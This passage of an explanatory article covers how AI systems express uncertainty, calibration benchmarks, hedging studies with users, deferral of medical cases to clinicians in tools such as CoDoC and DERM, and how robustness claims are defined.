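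Even the well-calibrated numbers on the puzzle did little to reflect the difficulty added by look-alike pieces. When the researchers made the description of a piece vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated beliefs roughly doubled. When they kept the description and added look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy barely changed. The model often shifted its belief to a look-alike and was almost as confident in it as it had been in the correct piece. For a doctor, such confident errors are worse, because she most needs a warning when a melanoma resembles an ordinary mole.

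### Asking ten times

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Counting the different answers would overstate the uncertainty, because a model can word the same advice in many ways. Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure called semantic entropy.

Suppose the doctor's question goes to the model ten times. Six replies recommend a biopsy within two weeks, three within three months, and one says that no biopsy is needed. With $p_m$ as the share of replies that have meaning $m$,

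$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural, and 0.90 nats is about 1.30 bits. The result would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, ten replies that gave identical advice in different words would also score 2.30.

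Agreement among the replies doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, just as it didn't for the five networks that all misread lesion B. If the training text repeats an outdated guideline, all ten replies may repeat it too, giving a semantic entropy of zero. High entropy can be harmless, because some questions have several good answers. Ten replies are also a small sample, so an answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from all ten 60% of the time.

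The method also takes a lot of computation. The model writes ten replies instead of one, and a second program determines which of them mean the same thing. If the replies are four paragraphs long, that program must first split them into separate claims and compare the claims one by one.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence in more accurate numbers, and Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work that did so. They also cite an argument that ordinary training on human ratings makes those numbers less accurate, because raters mark down expressions of doubt.

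The choice of reward matters. If the model earns a point for each right answer and nothing else counts, its stated confidence makes no difference to the reward. Developers can fix this by subtracting the squared error used in the Brier score. With $o$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ as the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = o - (c-o)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.30 for stating 100%, and 0.25 for stating 50%, so the true probability is the best number to give.

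The first term is needed too. Without it, a model could give an answer that was sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and pay no penalty at all. With both terms, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and comes with an honest confidence score earns

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

on average. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

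Such training only works on questions whose answers somebody can check. A model trained this way may be well calibrated on exam questions but not on advice about a particular patient.

### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of many models on one set of questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
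|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.14 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 |

Calibration can improve separately from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its calibration error was half as large. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also recent, but it was badly calibrated. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

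Results on newer models suggest that a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 of its answers were in that range, and their average confidence was 98.5%. At that level of confidence, about two should have been wrong, but 21 were. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely over the scale, which would have given a user more help in deciding which answers to check.

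Developers' models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, a task so hard that even the better ones were usually wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 22% and was right 15% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 14% and was right 11% of the time. The Claude models stated less confidence than their accuracy justified. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.4% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. Someone who had learned to discount one chatbot's stated confidence would therefore misjudge another's.

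Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to be more confident when it was right, but it changed its answers very easily when a user contradicted it.

### What "likely" means to different readers

By default, chatbots express doubt with words such as "probably" or "likely". These words have no fixed numerical value, so two doctors who read "probably benign" may infer different probabilities.

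Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, measured how much such readings vary and whether the variation affects decisions. They recruited 200 people in the UK for a five-round lottery. In each round, participants drew a ticket that paid either £2 or nothing and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random offer decided whether the sale went through, which gave participants a reason to name their true price. About a quarter of the participants saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%. The rest saw a phrase that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its reports, such as "likely", and afterwards wrote down what they thought each phrase meant.

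On average, they read "likely" as 69%, but individual readings ran from 25% to 100%. "Virtually certain" ranged from 20% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" from 2% to 100%. Some of the extreme values may come from careless participants. Still, the standard deviation for "likely" was 11 percentage points, so readings of 58% and 80% were both ordinary. ("Probably" wasn't among the phrases tested, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more precise.)

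People also valued the same chance less when they read it in words. A ticket with a 75% chance of winning £2 is worth 150 pence on average. Participants who saw the number asked for 154 pence, and those who saw "likely" asked for 140. Misreadings of "likely" do not seem to explain the gap. When Bodenberger and Thommes kept only the people who had read the word as about 75%, and matched the groups for age and sex, the estimated difference was 23 pence. They attribute the difference to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, since even someone who guesses the right number can't be sure of it. The estimates are rough because only 51 people saw numbers. There was no clear effect for the very low, low or very high chances.

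Words are a particular problem when a decision depends on a threshold. The doctor in the biopsy example should send a patient home only if the chance that the lesion is benign is above 95.2%. The IPCC's guideline defines "likely" as 66% to 100%, so even a doctor who knew the definition couldn't tell whether "likely benign" meant a chance above or below that threshold. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which printing a numerical range beside the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

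Numbers can also be ambiguous when they describe a whole paragraph. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the reply was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to "high" and "low".

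### "I'm not sure, but..."

Readers also infer confidence from text that doesn't state any. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared language models' internal confidence, based on their probabilities, with people's confidence after reading the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

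Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let all of them search the internet. Most participants also saw an answer to each question, with links to sources, attributed to a fictional search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on four and wrong on four. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

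| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| General hedges on half | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy. General hedges did the same, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, since 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. When the system was wrong, 33% of people who saw unhedged answers got the question right, compared with 65% of people without the AI.

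Surprisingly, the hedges helped even though the researchers had assigned them at random, so they gave no clue about which answers to doubt. Participants in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges seem to have made them more careful with all of the system's answers, which was appropriate because half of those answers were wrong.

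### Marking words, steps and sources

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of a long reply which part to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tried more detailed displays with 192 people, using medical questions of the same kind and answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Again, four of the eight answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a single score for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The fourth saw the words of the reply shaded in red, with less probable words in a darker shade.

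The shading was meant as a warning, but it raised people's agreement with the system from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points on right answers and by at least as much on wrong ones. Perhaps the many unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. Those words had high token probabilities, but as the Spitz naevus example shows, that can simply mean the wording was predictable.

The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But neither the diagram nor the other displays made people more accurate than those who saw no scores. The scores for the steps also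 came from the same model that had produced the wrong answers.

The experiment can't show that the amount of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and the scores came from different sources. The word scores came from token probabilities, and the other two came from the model's own statements. The researchers defend this as realistic, since designers would face the same combinations.

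More detail may help if the display also includes advice on how to use it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out the passages most in need of checking, gives reasons for doubting them and suggests what to do about each. In a test, 18 people who could check only part of a long text worked more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence markings, and found the work less demanding.

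Sources are the other common way to support a reply, and people say they want them. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common ways to check a reply, while asking how confident it was was among the least common. They then showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one short conversation about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

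The labels had small effects on first impressions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies at 3.77 when the label showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated correct replies at 3.77 and incorrect replies at 3.62. Before they learned whether a reply was correct, people trusted replies with source icons or a "high" or "low" label slightly more than replies with a percentage. Once the researchers revealed the answer, the type of label no longer affected trust, and correctness had a very large effect.

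That last result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the participants already knew that the recommended dose was wrong. A confidence label is meant to help people before they know whether an answer is right, and a patient may only find out by taking the drug. The participants also made no decisions and saw only one prepared screenshot. Their opinion of the system afterwards matters more for its later use. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, so a developer who displays exaggerated confidence may lose more of users' trust when the system is wrong.

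### What developers ask of their models

Hedges also depend on what developers train their models to write, and two large developers have published guidance on this. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec advise expressing uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. They rank outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should normally express doubt in ordinary language and give a number if the user asks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, includes being calibrated and open about confidence as part of honesty, and it also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

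According to both documents, false confidence and routine hedging are faults. OpenAI's ranking is more specific, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. If a confident wrong answer is only slightly worse than a hedged one, the model should rarely hedge. If it is 20 times as bad, as in the biopsy example, the model should hedge even when it is probably right. Neither document assigns probabilities to phrases as the IPCC does, so even when a model follows one of them, the doctor may not know how likely "probably" is.

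### Warnings that appear on every answer

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes", but a warning attached to every answer can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a doctor knows that a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions. If it hedges on all of them, a hedged answer has an 80% chance of being right, which the doctor already knew. If it hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones, a hedged answer has a 35% chance of being right and an unhedged one has a 94% chance.

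To test the difference on people, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the piece the AI had just placed. One group could see the board, and the rest had to judge from the AI's messages alone. In one version, the researchers added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong placements. In another, they added hedges wherever the model's stated beliefs were widely spread.

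| AI's message | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's beliefs | 60% | 50% |

Well-chosen hedges helped a great deal, but choosing them that well requires already knowing the answers. On the placements used in this study, the model's beliefs were no better than guessing at separating right placements from wrong ones (a discrimination of 0.5). Hedges based on those beliefs did more harm than good, because they led people to reject many more right placements than the description alone did, and only a few more wrong ones.

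The precise description may be the more practical result. It cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points without expressing any doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. A medical chatbot could similarly state its assumptions, for example that the mole hasn't grown. A doctor who knows the mole has grown would see the mistake, however confident the reply sounds.

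Even uninformative warnings can affect people's accuracy. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy because people had been trusting a poor system too much. The same hedges could do harm with a better system. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the system was right. If those effects stayed the same, the hedge would help on average only while the system was right less than about 74% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, but they show why results from a 2023 search engine may not hold for a current model that makes fewer mistakes.

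Longer general warnings have a similar limitation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people five health conversations with answers from GPT-5.2. One group saw only the standing notice. The others first read cards describing the risks of language models, with examples, and some also read about how the models work. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But readers of the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the standing notice). The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether people's decisions improved. Every group saw the notice, so the experiment also can't isolate the notice's effect.

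## Declining to answer and passing the case to a person

A system that is uncertain about a mole can also abstain, giving no answer and leaving the case to a doctor. A hospital can have doctors decide every case, so that they simply get no advice when the system abstains. Or it can let the system decide alone whenever it gives an answer, so that doctors see only the cases it declines. The second arrangement saves far more work, but nobody checks the system's answers.

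### Fewer answers, fewer errors

In the simplest method, selective prediction, the system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and refers the case to a doctor if it doesn't. Suppose developers test the mole-reading system on 1,000 lesions. The last column of this invented table counts 10 points for each wrong answer and 1 for each referral.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate on those answered | Referred | Total cost |
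|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% | 0 | 770 |
| 70% | 920 | 45 | 4.9% | 80 | 530 |
| 90% | 800 | 21 | 2.6% | 200 | 410 |
| 95% | 650 | 10 | 1.5% | 350 | 450 |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | 620 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the share of cases a system answers, called coverage, against the error rate on those cases. Coverage has a different meaning for prediction sets. The error rate falls steeply as the system answers fewer cases if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. If confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, the curve is flat, because abstaining removes both in equal proportion.

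### Chow's rule

The curve shows what a hospital can choose from, but not which point is best. Chow solved that problem in 1970 by putting a cost on each outcome, an approach that the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a referral. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, so the system should answer when

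$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 1, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. That threshold has the lowest total loss in the table.

The system doesn't need an exact probability to follow the rule. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Errors near the threshold, however, can change the decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed badly when the estimated probabilities were far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

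Separate thresholds also make sense when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the harm from a missed melanoma is 20, from a needless biopsy 1 and from a referral 0.5, and let $m$ be the probability of melanoma. Answering "benign" has an expected harm of $20m$, which is less than 0.5 only if $m$ is below 2.5%. Answering "malignant" has an expected harm of $1-m$, which is less than 0.5 only if $m$ is above 50%. The system therefore needs 97.5% confidence to call a lesion benign but only 50% to call it malignant, and it should refer a lesion that it considers 92% likely to be benign.

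Many hospitals would struggle to agree on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral. They can instead set the highest error rate they will accept and have the system answer as many cases as possible within it, or limit referrals to the number they can handle and make the error rate on the remaining cases as low as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for both.

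### When the doctor may be wrong too

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, however likely the doctor is to get that case right. But cases that are hard for a system are often hard for people too, as Zhang and colleagues found with their census predictions. Suppose the doctor is right on only 80% of the lesions referred to her. Each referral then costs 1 for her time and an average of 2 for her errors, a total of 3, and the best threshold drops from 90% to 70%. If the hospital kept the 90% threshold, its total cost would be 810, compared with 770 if it never referred anyone and 690 with the 70% threshold.

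Learning to defer takes this further by estimating, for each case, the probability $h$ that the doctor would be right. If $C_r$ now covers only her time, the system should refer the case when

$$(1-h)\,C_e + C_r < (1-p)\,C_e, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h - p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

With costs of 10 and 1, the doctor's chance of being right must exceed the model's by more than 10 percentage points. If she never makes mistakes, $h$ is 1 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

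A confidence threshold treats two lesions alike if the system is 80% confident about each. Learning to defer can send the doctor the one she would get right 95% of the time and leave the system the one she would get right only 70% of the time. To estimate $h$, the doctor's chance of being right, developers need past cases with both her answer and the correct one.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical version called CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in July 2023. Hospitals usually can't modify a commercial AI, so CoDoC leaves the AI as it is and adds a small second model that determines whether the AI's answer is used.

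The second model learns from the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, in each past case. It estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, among patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them, then calculates at which scores the clinician does better. Developers choose how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) illustrates the typical result, in which the AI decides when its score is very low or very high and the clinician decides in between.

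The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally interpret each mammogram there, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC referred cases to this process.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Human readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
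| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to raise specificity, CoDoC would have reduced the number of women called back for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per mammogram. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than with human readers, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Dvijotham and colleagues count specificity as preserved if it falls by less than five percentage points, and here it fell by one. Because only 1.6% of the women had cancer, even that one-point fall means about 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

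On data from Dhaka, CoDoC also raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a tuberculosis test. It didn't improve the two best systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases themselves and use up to ten separate ranges of scores for referral. Even then, it barely beat the two systems on their own, so no rule based only on the systems' confidence could have helped them much.

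CoDoC is a limited form of learning to defer, because its second model receives only the AI's score, not the image. It always makes the same deferral decision for two patients with the same score, even if a doctor would find one of the cases easy. The tests were simulations that combined the AI's scores with clinicians' past readings, so they assume that a radiologist would read a referred mammogram exactly as she had before.

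### Trials and services since 2025

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports newer evidence from a trial in Spain, in which the mammograms of 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, and the increase was too large to meet the trial's standard for recalls.

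Scans that the AI cleared couldn't add to the cancers found or the women recalled, so both increases presumably came from the AI's help with the remaining scans. The higher detection rate is therefore little help in estimating how many cancers the AI cleared by mistake, though the trial is good evidence that automatic clearing saves work.

The Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious and kept a person on every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI sent high-risk scans to two readers and all others to one. Reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Hospitals can therefore get most of the savings without letting the AI clear anyone alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025,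 also supports AI as a second reader but finds no adequate evidence for using it as an autonomous replacement.

DERM, a system used in England's National Health Service (NHS), is similar to the invented mole-reading system. It assesses photographs of lesions after a family doctor has made an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer. It can refer patients with suspicious lesions to a dermatologist and discharge the others with advice. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, allowed DERM's use while researchers gather more evidence. Early evidence suggests that automated use could roughly halve how many of these patients dermatologists have to see, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*.

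*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months at a hospital in the North West of England. DERM caught 95.3% of cancers, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. But only 46.5% of DERM's warnings were correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists' warnings.

DERM and the Spanish system can clear a patient without a doctor, but they send all other cases to one, including those the AI is confident are suspicious. In those confident cases, CoDoC would let the AI recall the patient on its own.

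### Who gets referred, and who does the work

Some groups of patients can be referred to a person more often than others. Daly (2025), who founded the company that makes DERM, reports in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that NICE wants a dermatologist to review patients with the two darkest skin types after DERM assesses them. The review protects these patients from mistakes like those on lesion B, but they can't get the quick all-clear that other patients can.

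A confidence threshold wouldn't necessarily refer the patients who most need a doctor. In the earlier example, answers the system gave with 80% confidence were right only 53% of the time for dark-skinned patients. An 80% threshold would let all those answers through, so the system would abstain too rarely for this group.

Unequal referral rates aren't always a fault. CoDoC referred women over 70 more often, although it had no information about age. The AI was worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women in this group, so the extra referrals recovered much of the lost accuracy. Hospitals should check each group's error rates and waiting times as well as its referral rate.

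Referrals also take up doctors' time, and avoiding each further error tends to take more of it. In the invented table, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% prevents 11 wrong answers but adds 150 referrals, or about 14 for each error. Whether the total workload grows depends on what doctors did before. It fell in Spain because two radiologists had been reading every scan. In a family practice where the doctor used to judge most moles herself, each referral lengthens the dermatologist's queue. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that DermaSensor, a device for family doctors in the United States, marks up to four in five benign lesions "refer". These referrals are warnings rather than abstentions, but they make the same work for the specialist.

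The amount of work can also change when a system moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites needed a new threshold because the data differed from those in the earlier study.

### What clinicians do when the system declines

Simulations like those for CoDoC assume that people decide a referred case as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and each cause needs its own treatment.

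Each clinician treated three patients on paper without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold all the wrong predictions, plus enough correct ones to make up 11% of the total. The table shows decisions about the conditions affected.

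| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew attention to the other conditions. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

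The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. Experience with decision-support tools may limit the increase, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was also older and contained more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

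An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, on a wildlife conservation task, found that deferral can reduce the harm from wrong advice. In that experiment, the AI showed either all its advice on a case or none of it. A system that gives a single diagnosis of a mole is more like this, because when it withholds the diagnosis, the user sees no other predictions that might suggest what its absence means.

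Users may also assume that any answer the system gives is safe. At the 90% threshold in the invented table, 21 of the 800 answers are wrong, and a doctor who looks closely only at the referred lesions will miss them. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this problem because the system withheld every wrong prediction. The chatbot users who saw Villavicencio and colleagues' shaded words may have made a similar mistake. A hospital could check for this problem by including some confident wrong answers when it tests a system with its staff.

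### Why "I don't know" loses marks

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but most tests of these models discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that two widely used exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, don't offer "I don't know" as an option. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to favour the ones that guess.

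*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero only when $p > t$. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. This is Chow's rule with an error cost of 10 and a referral cost of 1, after adding one point to every outcome. The paper recommends building such targets into the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, since most earlier penalties for errors appeared only in specialised ones.

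*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models with factual questions in fields such as health and law. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and scales the total to run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that developed the test, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when it launched in November 2025. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

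Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, at 68% of all questions, but its score implies that it answered another 22% wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, because it declined far more often. Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise abstained or answered in part. But it isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

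If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% sure, and that threshold is far too low for most medical decisions. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, Carbon's answers would still score above zero, while Fable's would score about −130. Both might have abstained more if the instructions had included the larger penalty.

Developers can use similar scoring in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Such a reward encourages the model to abstain when it is unsure, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that the reward doesn't ensure the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

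*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an evaluation by Machcha and colleagues in which language models that were good at diagnosis did not necessarily abstain when they should have. The paper's title also includes asking, which an image classifier can't do. A chatbot can ask whether a mole has grown before it passes the case on.

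## What robustness means and how it is measured

Confidence scores, prediction sets and referral thresholds depend on past cases, and new cases may differ, as they did for Google's mammography AI at its NHS trial sites. Buyers therefore ask for "robust" systems, but researchers use the word in many ways. Some mean resistance to attackers, while others mean steady performance on poor photographs or at a new hospital. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that computer vision researchers have even used it to mean accuracy on a held-out test set.

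### Robust in what, against what, and how far

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that these uses share a structure. A claim of robustness is complete only if it names what must stay stable (the target), under which changes (the modifier, and the domain of changes that count), and within what tolerance. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust if

$$d(T,\; T_{M=m}) \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } m \text{ in the domain } D,$$

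where $T_{M=m}$ is the target after somebody sets the modifier $M$ to $m$, $d$ measures how far the target has moved, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

For the invented mole-reading system, the target might be accuracy, the modifier might be the source of the photographs, and the domain might be five hospitals that plan to buy it. Suppose accuracy is 92% on the developers' own test set and 84% at one of the five hospitals. Because accuracy drops by eight percentage points, the system passes there if the tolerance is ten points but fails if it is five. Freiesleben and Grote say that the tolerance should be lower for clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

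A robustness claim must hold for every scenario it covers, whereas uncertainty weights each scenario by its probability. If accuracy stays at 92% in 99 clinics and drops to 40% in one, the average is still above 91%, but a robustness claim covering all 100 clinics is false. Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness more useful for evaluating a whole system, and uncertainty more useful for evaluating the single prediction in front of a doctor.

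The verdict can also depend on the target. In the earlier example of a move from a dermatology clinic to a family practice, the system's accuracy rose from 87% to 90%, because benign lesions were more common in the practice and it was better at those. But the share of its warnings that were right fell from 77% to 14%. A developer could truthfully call this system robust in accuracy. (The target can also be the calibration of its confidence scores, which needs separate tests.)

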